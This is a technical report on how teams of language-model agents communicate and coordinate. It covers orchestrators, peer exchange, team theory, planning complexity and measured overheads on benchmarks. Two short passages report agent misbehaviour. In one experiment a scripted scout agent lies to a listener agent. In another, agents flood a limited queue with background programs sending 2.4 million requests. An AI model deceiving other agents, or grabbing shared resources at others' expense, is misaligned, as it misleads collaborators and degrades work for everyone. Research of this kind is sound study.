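# Communication, Central Orchestration and Misdirected Tasks in Teams of Language-Model Agents

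## Four ways to arrange a team of agents

A team of language-model agents is a group of AI programs that share one job. Companies and researchers build such teams to write software, search the web and analyse documents, usually because the job is too long for one program or because several parts of it can be done at the same time. The builder has to decide early whether the agents send each other messages while they work, and whether one of them directs the others. Leaving out messages saves time and computing power, but the parts of the work may then fail to fit together. Builders often address this by putting one agent in charge, though that agent can send tasks to the wrong agent.

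### Agents, tools and context

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on vast quantities of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. By itself the model only reads and writes text. An agent is such a model running in a loop. It reads the text in front of it, picks an action, and reads the result before picking the next one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any software that the model can call by writing a request, such as a web search, a file editor or a command that runs a program's tests. A layer of ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result. *AECP* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, calls this layer by its common name, the harness.

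An agent's context is all the text it can see when it decides what to do next: its instructions, its earlier actions and their results, the files it has opened, any messages that have arrived. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as a recursion. In slightly simplified notation, the history h₀ starts as the description of the task, and at each step t

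aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + (aₜ, oₜ).

Here π is the model's choice of an action, E is the environment's response (such as a search result or a failed test), and the plus sign means that the harness adds the new pair to the end of the history. The history cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, which is a limit on the number of tokens it can take in. According to Anthropic's guide, models also recall details less accurately as the window fills.

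In a team, each agent has its own h in this recursion. What one agent reads or decides enters another agent's context only if something puts it there. A message between agents is text added to the recipient's history.

### The running example

Members of a small lending library want its web program to have a page that lists the books they have on loan. A new function on the server, the machine that holds the library's records, must look up a member's loans and send them out. The new page, in the member's browser, must call that function and show the loans in a table. One agent writes the server function and another writes the page. When the example needs a team of three, a third agent writes automatic tests for the feature.

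The two sides have a dependency, meaning that the right way to do one depends on how the other is done. Suppose the server agent sends the loans as a list and gives each loan a field `due` for the return date. The page agent, working from the same request, expects a dictionary (a structure that stores each loan under the book's number) and looks for a field `due_date`. Either choice is good code. Because the two agents edited different files, a tool that combines their edits finds no conflict, and the member sees an empty table when they open the page.

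Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, describe almost the same mismatch, in which a lookup function returns a list to a caller that expects a dictionary. They use it to illustrate complementary tasks, in which the agents must agree on a shared interface and neither agent's work passes the joint test alone. The library feature requires agreement on several other choices, including the address the page uses to call the server, the date format, and the reply for a member with no loans.

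### One agent, then four kinds of team

The baseline is a single agent that does the whole job. It writes the server function first, and the function is still in its context when it writes the page, so it can read the field name instead of guessing it. It has no other agents to message. However, it does one thing at a time, and everything it reads accumulates in one context window. Kim and colleagues still count an agent as single when it criticises and revises its own draft, since this all happens within one loop.

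**Independent agents** each work on their part of the job without communicating, then pass their outputs to an aggregator, the step that combines them. Kim and colleagues' aggregator only concatenates the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote, so any gain over the single agent must come from working in parallel, not from catching mistakes. Mediratta and colleagues, whose agents write code, try three aggregators: one applies both sets of edits as they stand, one merges them with Git (the standard tool for combining versions of a program), and one passes any remaining conflict to a language model trained to resolve it. Even that model receives only the finished edits and cannot query the server agent about why the field is `due`.

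An **orchestrator with workers** is a team in which a central agent, the orchestrator, splits the job, gives each worker a brief (its instructions and background), and combines what the workers return. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this network as hub-and-spoke and notes that the workers generally cannot see the full task. In the library, the orchestrator can prevent the empty table by adding one line to both briefs, saying that the reply is a list and the date field is `due`. Without that line, the two workers start from the same position as independent agents. A task is misdirected when the orchestrator splits, assigns, briefs or orders the work wrongly.

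The result depends a good deal on how many rounds the orchestrator runs. A round is one pass of sending out work and collecting the results. In a single round, the orchestrator learns the server worker's field name only after the page worker has also finished, so it needs a second round to send the page back for correction. The result also depends on what the workers report. Anthropic's guide describes workers that use tens of thousands of tokens or more on their part of a job and return a summary, often of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which may leave out the field name. Kim and colleagues list other settings the designer has to choose: whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory carries over from round to round, and when the team stops.

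In **peer exchange**, no agent is in charge. Agents send updates directly to each other or post them where all can read them. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement with two agents that each add a feature to the same program. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature, works on its own copy of the code, and can write to the other in plain language at any time. The harness adds each new message to the recipient's context at the recipient's next step. In the setup used by Mediratta and colleagues, agents must check for messages themselves, by rereading a shared file that they all add to and by opening their own separate inboxes. The server agent may therefore announce its field name in time, but the page agent may still write the table without having read the message.

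The **hybrid** keeps the orchestrator and adds some links between workers. One example is the team feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature as experimental and off by default. A lead agent creates the tasks and combines the results. The other agents take tasks from a shared list and can message one another by name through a mailbox. The documentation recommends the feature for, among other uses, changes that span the back end, the front end and the tests, with one agent on each. Each agent starts with the lead's brief and the project's general files, but not the lead's conversation.

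The table shows the message pattern of each arrangement for three working agents. S writes the server side, P writes the page and T writes the tests. O is an orchestrator, a fourth agent, and A is the aggregator. The message count excludes the user's original request.

| Arrangement | Who sends to whom | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | 0 |
| Independent agents | S, P and T each send to A, once, at the end | 3 in all |
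| Orchestrator with workers | O sends to S, P and T; each of them replies to O | 6 per round |
| Peer exchange | S and P, S and T, P and T, in both directions | 6 per round, or 3 if each agent posts once where all can read |
| Hybrid | as with the orchestrator, plus some peer links, for instance between S and P | 6 per round plus the peer messages |

An orchestrator with n workers needs 2n messages per round, while n peers who each write separately to all the others need n(n − 1). The two counts are equal at n = 3, but at n = 10 the orchestrator design needs 20 messages and the peers need 90. A shared board reduces the peers' count to n posts, although every agent then has to read all of them. Kim and colleagues use a coarser count, n exchanges per round for both designs. Message counts are a poor guide to how many tokens a team uses, since messages differ in length and agents also use tokens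 acting on them. Measured overheads appear later in this report.

These designs come from research on multi-agent systems that is decades older than language models. For example, *Cooperation without Communication* (1986), a conference paper, covers agents that do not exchange messages. In 2023 and 2024, frameworks such as CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev built teams of agents from language models, often giving them office roles such as product manager and programmer. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) surveys all four frameworks.

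### Communication is not coordination

Communication is passing messages between agents. Coordination is fitting their actions together so that the joint result works. *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) describes coordination as "the process of managing dependencies among activities". By that standard, the library team has coordinated on the date field if the page reads the field that the server sends, however the match came about.

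Recent papers define coordination differently. Kim and colleagues define it as the strategic direction of the agents' activities. This suits a team with an orchestrator, but they acknowledge that coordination and communication are intertwined in peer exchange. Khatua and colleagues include communication in their definition of coordination as the capability "to act and communicate in accordance with other agents/humans". Malone and Crowston's definition is the most useful for comparing teams that exchange messages with teams that don't, because it doesn't specify how a team manages its dependencies.

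A team can manage them in several ways without communicating. A developer can fix the plan beforehand and write the address and the field names into both agents' instructions. A shared convention can also do this. Claude Code loads the same project file into the context of every agent on a team, so if that file has a rule that all date fields end in `_date`, the server agent and the page agent have good reason to pick the same kind of name. Or the page agent can read the server code. Mediratta and colleagues call this implicit coordination, in which an agent infers what others are doing from the code or its history and adapts its own work to suit. This only works if the server code already exists and the page agent can see it, and in experiments with parallel agents each one often works on a private copy until the end. Running the agents in sequence avoids this problem but loses the time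 that parallel work would have saved.

Shared files blur the boundary a little. A notes file in which agents leave updates for each other is a message channel, so a team that uses one is doing peer exchange even if no agent addresses another by name. Server code that the page agent happens to read is not a message, because the server agent wrote it to make the program run.

Agents can also exchange many messages without coordinating. The server agent and the page agent could trade twenty messages about progress, colours and the wording of the heading without mentioning the date field. Or they could agree on `due_date`, and the server agent could then write `due` anyway. *AECP* describes the general form of this second failure, in which agents communicate but then act inconsistently with what they said. Tran and colleagues also write that working together "goes beyond communication".

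In the literature, "no inter-agent communication" can mean either that agents work independently and exchange nothing with anyone before the end, or that workers report to an orchestrator and never to each other. If the server agent discovers a fact halfway through, an independent agent cannot pass it to the page agent. A worker with an orchestrator can report the fact, but the page agent learns it only if the orchestrator includes it in a later brief. A poor result for one design is therefore weak evidence against the other.

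Product names don't reliably indicate a team's design. In Claude Code, a subagent is a worker that returns its result to the agent that called it, as in the pure orchestrator design. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents can also message each other if the calling agent named them when it started them, so a team of named subagents is a hybrid.

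## What is saved and what is lost when agents do not communicate

A silent team, meaning a team of independent agents, can do the same job as a communicating team with fewer tokens and in less time, but only when the parts of the job have few dependencies. The argument for such a team has four premises, which are mostly true: messages use tokens and take time, each message passes on only part of what its sender knows, agents that never wait for each other can all work at once, and agents that never hear from each other can't mislead each other.

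### Testing the argument

An agent uses tokens to write a message, and the recipient uses tokens to read it. The message then takes up part of the recipient's context window for the rest of the job. If the sender needs an answer, it may also have to wait. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which reports experiments on groups of Claude agents, for agents "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it", whereas people in organisations may spend a long time in meetings before they start work. If the server agent would have to explain the whole library program to the page agent, it might as well write the page itself. Most dependencies need far less explanation. The server agent can state the name of the date field in ten words, and if the page agent guesses the name wrongly, it may spend a long time debugging.

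The point about partial messages is weaker. A three-line message from an agent that has read forty files omits nearly all of their content, but it still conveys more than silence. The point therefore favours silence only if a partial message does more harm than none. That can't happen with ideal decision-makers, according to team theory, a branch of economics about groups whose members share a goal but have different information. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) explains that more accurate information can't lower such a team's expected payoff, because a member can always ignore it and decide as before. Language models fall short of this ideal because they recall details less accurately as their context fills, which is a reason to keep messages short.

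Working in parallel saves time, but repairing mismatches between the agents' work can cancel the saving. Suppose the server function takes 10 minutes, the page 14 and the tests 9. One agent needs 33 minutes for all three, while three independent agents finish in 14, plus the time to join their outputs. If the joined program shows an empty table, an agent has to find out why and change either the server function or the page, and this repair can only start after the parallel work is over. A 20-minute repair brings the total to 34 minutes, slightly longer than one agent would have taken.

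Messages can mislead. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of the scouts lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable, though it could have noticed contradictions between the reports. As the scout lied more often, routing accuracy fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Without the scouts, the listener would have avoided the lies but had no information about the world.

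Keeping agents from communicating also doesn't prevent mistakes they bring with them. Agents that run on the same model and have similar contexts tend to act alike, so when one makes a bad decision, many others probably make it too. If three copies misread the user's request in the same way without communicating, their agreement looks like evidence that they read it correctly.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) describes a case in which agents lose nothing by not communicating. The job splits into parts, each agent's actions affect only its own part, and each agent observes its own part without learning anything about the others. The team's reward is the sum of the agents' separate rewards. Under these conditions, each agent can solve its own part as a single-agent problem, and the agents' best individual plans together form the best plan for the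 team.

Searching many programs for security flaws comes fairly close to this, and much closer than writing a single program does, because a flaw that one agent misses doesn't undermine another agent's finding. Anthropic runs independent agents in parallel on such searches, and a later section compares them with a group of 45 agents that could communicate.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) offers another test by applying the CALM theorem, a result about distributed computer systems, to teams of agents. According to the theorem, programs can reach a consistent result without coordination if and only if they add information and never withdraw or change it. Agents that append findings to a list can therefore work without coordination, but agents that rewrite each other's functions can't. Coordination here means stopping until the others agree, which is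 narrower than its meaning in this report, so agents that work without it may still exchange data. The theorem also covers only consistency, and a consistent list can still contain duplicate findings.

### Four kinds of dependency

Malone and Crowston sort dependencies into types and list ways to manage each. Their types, with one addition, cover most of what can go wrong in the library.

**Shared resources.** Suppose the server agent and the page agent test their code on the same copy of the library's database. The server agent deletes all the loans to check what its code returns for a member with no loans. The page agent then sees an empty table and starts looking for a bug in its own code. Malone and Crowston's remedies for shared resources include first come, first served, priority order, budgets, a manager's decision and bidding. Some of these work without messages between the agents.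 A developer can give each agent fixed time slots, or remove the dependency by giving each its own copy of the database.

Economists have found a case in which a team loses very little when its members don't communicate about a shared resource. Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a team with a resource manager and many process managers who each make a local decision. They compared a team in which the process managers know only their own conditions with one that shares more information, and found that the extra communication has approximately no value when the team is large. The resource manager has full information in both versions, so the result supports using workers who don't message each other but do have a well-informed orchestrator. We can infer little from it about a team of independent agents.

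In a **producer and consumer** relationship, one activity makes something that another uses. The test agent can't run its tests until the server function exists and has reached it. Malone and Crowston call the first requirement a prerequisite constraint and the second a transfer. In their account, a team can manage prerequisites by putting the activities in sequence, tracking progress, or notifying the consumer when the producer has finished. In a silent team, the developer can start the test agent last and lose some of the parallel work, or have it write tests for code it has never seen.

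**Matching interfaces.** The consumer must also be able to use what the producer makes. This fails when the page looks for `due_date` and the server sends `due`. Malone and Crowston suggest setting a standard, asking the users what they need, or having the users take part in the design. Only the standard works for silent agents, and someone has to set it before they start. Their survey also mentions cases where several people must accept one choice, such as the colour of a rug in a shared office. The date format is a choice of this kind, since all the library's pages should use the same one, though no format is much better than another.

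**Duplicated effort.** Both agents need a function that turns a stored date into "3 May", and each writes its own. The program works, but the second function is wasted work, and anyone who changes the format later has to find both copies. Malone and Crowston's table doesn't include this type. The nearest category is the "common object" in Crowston's *A Taxonomy Of Organizational Dependencies and Coordination Mechanisms*. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two Mars rovers that waste resources by running the same experiment. They add that repeating an experiment can be worthwhile if the rovers run it at different times of day and so collect better data. Similarly, two agents that write tests independently may catch more errors than one, so a developer may want the duplication.

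The four types need different handling. Agents can get their interfaces to match by making the same choice, but they avoid duplicated effort, and many clashes over shared resources, by making different ones. This difference matters a great deal when the agents are copies of one model.

### When a message is worth sending

Team theory turns the choice between silence and communication into a comparison of two numbers. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory from the 1950s on, and Garicano and Prat set out its basic model. Let x be the state of the world. Member i observes a signal yᵢ = ηᵢ(x), which may reveal only part of x, and chooses an action aᵢ = αᵢ(yᵢ), where αᵢ is the member's decision rule. The team as a whole receives a payoff that depends on x and on all the actions. For a given pattern η of who observes what, write V(η) for the expected payoff when everyone uses the best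 available decision rules. If η′ is the same pattern with one message added, and the message costs c, the team should send it when

V(η′) − V(η) > c.

The left side is the expected loss that the message prevents. In the library, x includes the field name that the server agent chose. A message lets the page agent's decision rule depend on that name, rather than only on the user's request and its own instructions.

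Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, describe a shortcut from STEAM, an earlier system for coordinating software agents. An agent sends a message when

τ · Cₘ > C꜀,

where τ is the probability that the team miscoordinates without the message, Cₘ is the cost of that failure and C꜀ is the cost of communicating. STEAM applies the rule when an agent sees that the team has reached its goal and others may carry on working towards it.

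Suppose the page agent has a 27% chance of choosing the wrong field name, a repair takes 8,000 tokens, and sending and reading the right name takes 200. The message avoids an expected 0.27 × 8,000 = 2,160 tokens of repair, so the server agent should send it. It would be worth sending for any chance of error above 2.5%. But posting the name to thirty agents, at 200 tokens each, uses 6,000 tokens, which is more than the message saves if only the page agent uses the field. A note that the server function is half finished isn't worth sending if the page agent would do the same thing either way.

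Estimating τ is hard because the sender has to judge what the other agent will do if it hears nothing. Pynadath and Tambe derive an exact condition for when an agent should announce that the team has reached its goal. Checking it requires summing the rewards over every possible sequence of states and observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the job. STEAM's rule takes almost no time to compute, but in Pynadath and Tambe's analysis it leads to unnecessary messages in a significant range of situations.

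Agents can also stay silent unless something unusual happens. Garicano and Prat model this as management by exception, in which members work alone until one observes a signal from an agreed list, and then everyone shares what they know at a fixed cost. The team has to decide which signals belong on the list. For the library, the developer could write `due` into both agents' instructions and tell the server agent to send a message only if it has to use another name.

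*Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation* (Arrow, 1982) examines how much an agreement made beforehand can achieve without communication. Several managers each hold an uncertain amount of a different resource, and each knows only their own amount. Making one unit of a joint product takes one unit of every resource. Managers can also keep units for another use, where they are worth less. If one manager sends more than the others can match, the excess is wasted. Arrow proves that the best rule without communication is a common ceiling x*, where each manager sends everything they have up to x* and keeps the rest.

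Take two managers whose supplies are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let a unit kept back be worth a quarter of a unit of the joint product. The best ceiling is the point where a slightly higher one would gain as much joint output as it loses in the other use:

(1 − x*)² = ½(1 − x*), which gives x* = ½.

The left side is the probability that both managers have more than x*. With this ceiling the expected total is about 0.354. If the managers told each other their supplies, both would send exactly the smaller amount, and the expected total would be about 0.417, so that exchange is worth at most 0.0625 to them. If they had no rule and sent everything, the expected total would be 0.333. The agreed ceiling achieves a quarter of the gain that full information would bring over sending everything, and requires no messages once the work has begun.

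The theory cannot determine the cost of communication, which has to come from outside the model. Garicano and Prat consider this its main weakness. For language-model agents, the cost has to be measured, and the next section covers those measurements.

### Matching and spreading

The 27% chance of error can come from a simple model of how agents choose. Suppose two agents must pick the same convention and can't communicate. Each picks option i with probability pᵢ, independently of the other. They both pick option i with probability pᵢ², so the probability that they match is

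M = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ².

With four equally likely options, the probability M that two agents choose the same one is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If both agents strongly prefer the same option, with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, then M is 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73. The agents match almost three times as often, although neither knows anything about the other's choice. They still choose different options 27% of the time.

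Game theorists call an option that stands out in this way a focal point, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who want to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place may both go to the main station. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to more than 20 models and compares their choices with people's. Focal points only help if the same option stands out to everyone involved. According to the study, coordination between people and models may fail if this is not the case. Copies of one model have an advantage here because they start with the same preferences.

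Even a strong shared preference doesn't help much if agents have many choices to match. The two sides of the library feature have five to agree on, including the field name and the date format. If each choice matches with probability 0.73, independently of the others, all five match with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. Independence is a rough assumption, because an agent that guesses one convention correctly may well guess related ones too. Still, a team that can usually match one choice without communicating will usually fail to match all five.

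In the reverse task, the agents should each pick a different file to work on. The formula is the same, but M is now the probability of a collision. Two agents with the strong preference collide 73% of the time, while two that choose evenly among four files collide 25% of the time. For two agents with the same probabilities, the chances of matching and of spreading out add up to one, so any preference that raises one lowers the other by the same amount.

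If the second agent is a different model, with probabilities qᵢ, the two match with probability p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ. If each prefers a different option with probability 0.85, they match only 9% of the time, which is bad when they need to choose the same convention but good when they need to divide up files. Garicano and Prat report a general version of this result, which Prat proved in 2002. A team should have similar members when it gains from matching actions, and different members when it gains from actions that differ.

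The most extreme case is a group of identical agents that always make the same choice. *DPBench* (2026) tests language models with the dining philosophers, a classic computer science puzzle. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat. They can escape only if something makes them act differently from one another, such as random choices, different instructions or messages that give them different plans.

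### Copies of one model in practice

Anthropic observed both halves of this pattern in August 2026. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game together, 30 agents on the same model came online at the same time. Each could create a branch, which is a named line of work in Git, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop". Those 18 agents account for 153 of the 435 possible pairs in the group, so at least 35% of pairs had matching names, even though the agents could have chosen any name. That would be an excellent result if the task had been to agree on a name, but only one branch in a shared repository can have a given name, so agents that each want their own branch need to choose different names.

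The agents in the early version presumably had a shared forum, since Anthropic describes one for the game experiment in general. But a forum doesn't help an agent that chooses a name before anyone has posted. For that decision, agents that start at the same time are in the same position as independent agents. A team could avoid the problem by starting the agents one after another, or by requiring each to announce its choice and read the others' before acting.

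It could also do so without messages. If each agent added a random four-digit number to its branch name, the expected number of matching pairs would be 435/10,000, or about 0.04, even if all 30 agents had chosen the same words. The number would have to come from a random number generator, since copies of one model may also tend to produce the same digits. Numbering the agents in their instructions would work even better, because agent 7 could then name its branch "agent-7". Neither method would help agents that need to agree on a field name.

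In another experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. When they had no other means to coordinate, they quickly started background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking more often is a sensible way for a single agent to get in ahead of the others, but when all of them do it, they fill the queue with requests and hardly any work gets done. The agents got in each other's way without ever exchanging a message, which counts against the premise that silent agents run fully in parallel.

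Anthropic doesn't report the same test with a communication channel, so the figures don't show how much one would have helped. It suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that whether this works depends on the prompts and the model's tendency to collaborate. A fixed limit of one request per agent per minute might have been enough. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to work together and each make something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

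The two failures come from a small number of runs with one company's models. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. But if a company starts thirty copies of one agent with the same prompt, they all begin with the same model and the same history.

### How hard it is to plan for silence

Computer scientists have studied how hard it is in general to work out in advance what each silent agent should do in every situation. In their model, several agents share one reward, and each acts on its own observations. A plan tells each agent what to do after any sequence of observations it might have. The problem is to decide whether some plan reaches a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps.

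Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in polynomial time, even for two agents. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time needed is probably doubly exponential. A polynomial-time method does exist for a single agent that sees the whole state of the world.

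The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous grid, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule. For example, the same position must get the same tile, and neighbouring positions must get tiles that fit together. Neither agent knows the other's position, so the only safe plan is for both to follow one valid layout of the entire grid, and it is hard to find out whether such a layout exists. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need two tiles that fit.

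Free messages are therefore very valuable. Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages are free, instant and reliable, no strategy beats sharing everything the agents observe, because they can then plan like one agent that sees all of it. The table gives their results for different assumptions about what the agents observe. Problems in P have a polynomial-time method. For the hardest problems in NP and PSPACE, all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The hardest problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time method.

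| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Part of the state stays hidden from all of them | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| None of them observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference in the top and bottom rows, because the agents either know everything already or have nothing to tell each other. In the two middle rows, messages make planning easier only if sending them carries no penalty. Otherwise, the agents also have to work out when a message is worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein likewise find that adding communication that carries a penalty leaves the worst case as hard as before, although it can improve the team's results.

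Language-model agents belong in the middle column, since every message they write or read uses tokens. A team of them can still often do well, because the theorems are about the best possible plan in the worst case, and a merely good plan is often enough. The formal model also lets agents share all their information while they plan and stop communicating only when they act. A developer who knows which choices the two sides of the library feature have to agree on can write those choices into both agents' instructions in five lines. This is harder when the choices only emerge during the work, as they often do in a large program.

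## What coordination costs, measured on the same tasks

In a large comparison of all five arrangements, teams that communicated succeeded about as often as one agent but took more than three times as many turns. Teams of independent agents took the fewest turns of any team, though still 58% more than one agent, and were the least successful teams. Kim and colleagues, of Google and MIT, posted this study in December 2025 with 180 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one set of tasks, and later extended it to 260. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) then published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

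### The tasks and the teams

The study uses six benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Finance Agent has 50 questions for a junior financial analyst, most of which would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. BrowseComp-Plus has 100 questions that require information from several websites. Workbench has 100 office jobs, such as managing emails and calendars, and PlanCraft has 100 Minecraft problems that require an agent to craft an item from the materials it holds. The extension added 20 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's fix must pass the program's tests, and 20 command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench.

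The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT-5 and its smaller versions, Google's Gemini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Teams had three working agents, and any orchestrator was a fourth. Every arrangement used the same tools and task instructions, so better prompts can't explain the differences. Kim and colleagues write that they held the computing budget equal, but their settings contradict this.

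### Overhead and efficiency

Kim and colleagues count turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and add them up across the team. If T is the average number of turns per task, coordination overhead is

O = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%.

One agent takes 7.2 turns and a team with an orchestrator takes 27.7, so the orchestrator's overhead is (27.7 − 7.2)/7.2, or 285%. Efficiency divides the success rate S by the relative number of turns:

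E = S / (T_team / T_single).

For the orchestrator this is 0.463/3.85, or 0.120. The same calculations reproduce all the figures in the study:

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Mean success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 58% | 0.370 | 0.234 |
| Peer exchange | 26.1 | 263% | 0.477 | 0.132 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 0.463 | 0.120 |
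| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.452 | 0.074 |

Independent agents use 16 fewer turns per task than a team with an orchestrator, but their success rate is 9 percentage points lower. Which is better depends on how much harm a failure does. Dividing turns by success rate gives about 31 turns per successful task for independent agents and 60 for a team with an orchestrator, so independent agents are the better choice if someone can easily spot and discard failures. But one agent needs only about 15 turns per success, so on these averages independent agents can improve on one agent only in speed. If three independent agents share their 11.4 turns evenly, each takes 3.8, and the user waits roughly half as long as for one agent.

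The success rates in the table match the averages of the four original benchmarks, although the extended version presents them as results for all 260 configurations. Giving each of the six benchmarks equal weight changes the rates to 0.455 for one agent, 0.379 for independent agents, 0.439 for an orchestrator, 0.437 for the hybrid, and between 0.45 and 0.46 for peer exchange. The peer exchange figure is uncertain because its scores on the four original benchmarks average 0.488, not the published 0.477. Independent agents are still last by a clear margin, but the gap between one agent and peer exchange is too small to show which is better.

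Agents duplicated work in some of the extra turns. Kim and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.48 for independent agents, 0.41 with an orchestrator and 0.50 for peer exchange. They define redundancy in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed. Under either definition, peers overlapped about as much as independent agents, even though they could message each other.

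It is harder to tell how overhead grows with team size. Kim and colleagues fit the formula T = 2.72(n + 0.5)^1.724 for the number of turns T taken by n agents, which predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. But they fitted it to the averages for each arrangement, and those teams had only three or four agents. The formula also doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of arrangement. It gives about 24 turns for three agents, but independent agents took 11.4 and peers took 26.1. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and peers running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

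Larger teams may also do worse because some agents have nothing to do. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams with 1,902 runs in its main collection, avoids this by using chains of up to sixteen steps. Each time the team doubles in size, the number of steps per agent halves, from four to two to one, so even the largest team has no idle agents.

### Unequal budgets

Kim and colleagues write that all arrangements used the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average, but their appendix lists very different limits on iterations. A single agent could run its loop at most 10 times. Three peers each had three rounds of three iterations, or 27 iterations in total. Under an orchestrator, three workers each had three iterations per round for up to five rounds, or at most 45 in total, not counting the orchestrator's own.

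The study's "success per 1,000 tokens" figures don't fit equal budgets either. One agent scores 67.7 and the orchestrator 21.5, but they succeed almost equally often, so their scores would be nearly the same if they used equal numbers of tokens. The scores are also impossible as labelled, since an attempt takes thousands of tokens and can succeed only once. If the unit is really a million tokens, they imply about 6,900 tokens per attempt for one agent and 21,500 for the orchestrator. The turn counts are therefore the safer measure of overhead.

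*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for comparisons with unequal budgets. A team's gain counts only if the baseline used at least as many resources, and a baseline that did at least as well with no more resources rules out a gain. The paper classes the budgets in Kim and colleagues' study as approximately matched, which seems generous given the limits of 10, 27 and 45 iterations. Under the rule, a communicating team's losses in that study count against it because it had a larger budget. Its gains don't show that coordination helped, because one agent with 45 iterations might have gained as much.

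The token budgets were also small. Each worker in Anthropic's guide uses tens of thousands of tokens, several times what a whole team had here. Each message took up a larger share of the budget as a result, so these results may overstate the relative overhead of coordination on long jobs.

### Why the result depends on the task

The averages don't show the very large differences between tasks. The next table gives a single agent's success rate and each team's change relative to it. The figures for SWE-bench Verified, and for peer exchange on Terminal-Bench, are derived from the study's results for individual models.

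| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Orchestrator | Peer exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | −70% | −50.3% | −41% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.522 | −15% | −3% | −5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.344 | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6% |

The finance questions split into parts with few dependencies. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes execution traces from the study, which record what each agent wrote and did. In these traces, three workers separately covered regulation and news, company filings, and the effects on operations, and an orchestrator combined their findings. A worker can read the filings without knowing what another has found in the news, because the findings only need to be combined when the answer is written.

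Independent agents also raised success on these questions, from 0.349 to about 0.548, while the orchestrator raised it to 0.631. Agents that exchanged nothing until the end therefore achieved about seven tenths of the orchestrator's gain, and their improvement may come from parallel work or from the extra turns. The orchestrator's direction could have added at most the remaining three tenths, and the orchestrator also had more turns to work with.

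In PlanCraft, each step changes the inventory that the next step draws on. To make a wooden pickaxe, a player turns logs into planks, turns some planks into sticks, and then combines the two. An agent that plans the last step without knowing how many planks became sticks may count on planks that are gone. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to splitting a strictly sequential job into parts, which only adds coordination. Banu illustrates the overhead with a bug fix in three ordered steps of 100 tokens each, which takes one agent 300 tokens. Three agents that each do one step need two handovers. If each handover takes 25 tokens to send and 20 to work out what the summary left out, the total is 390.

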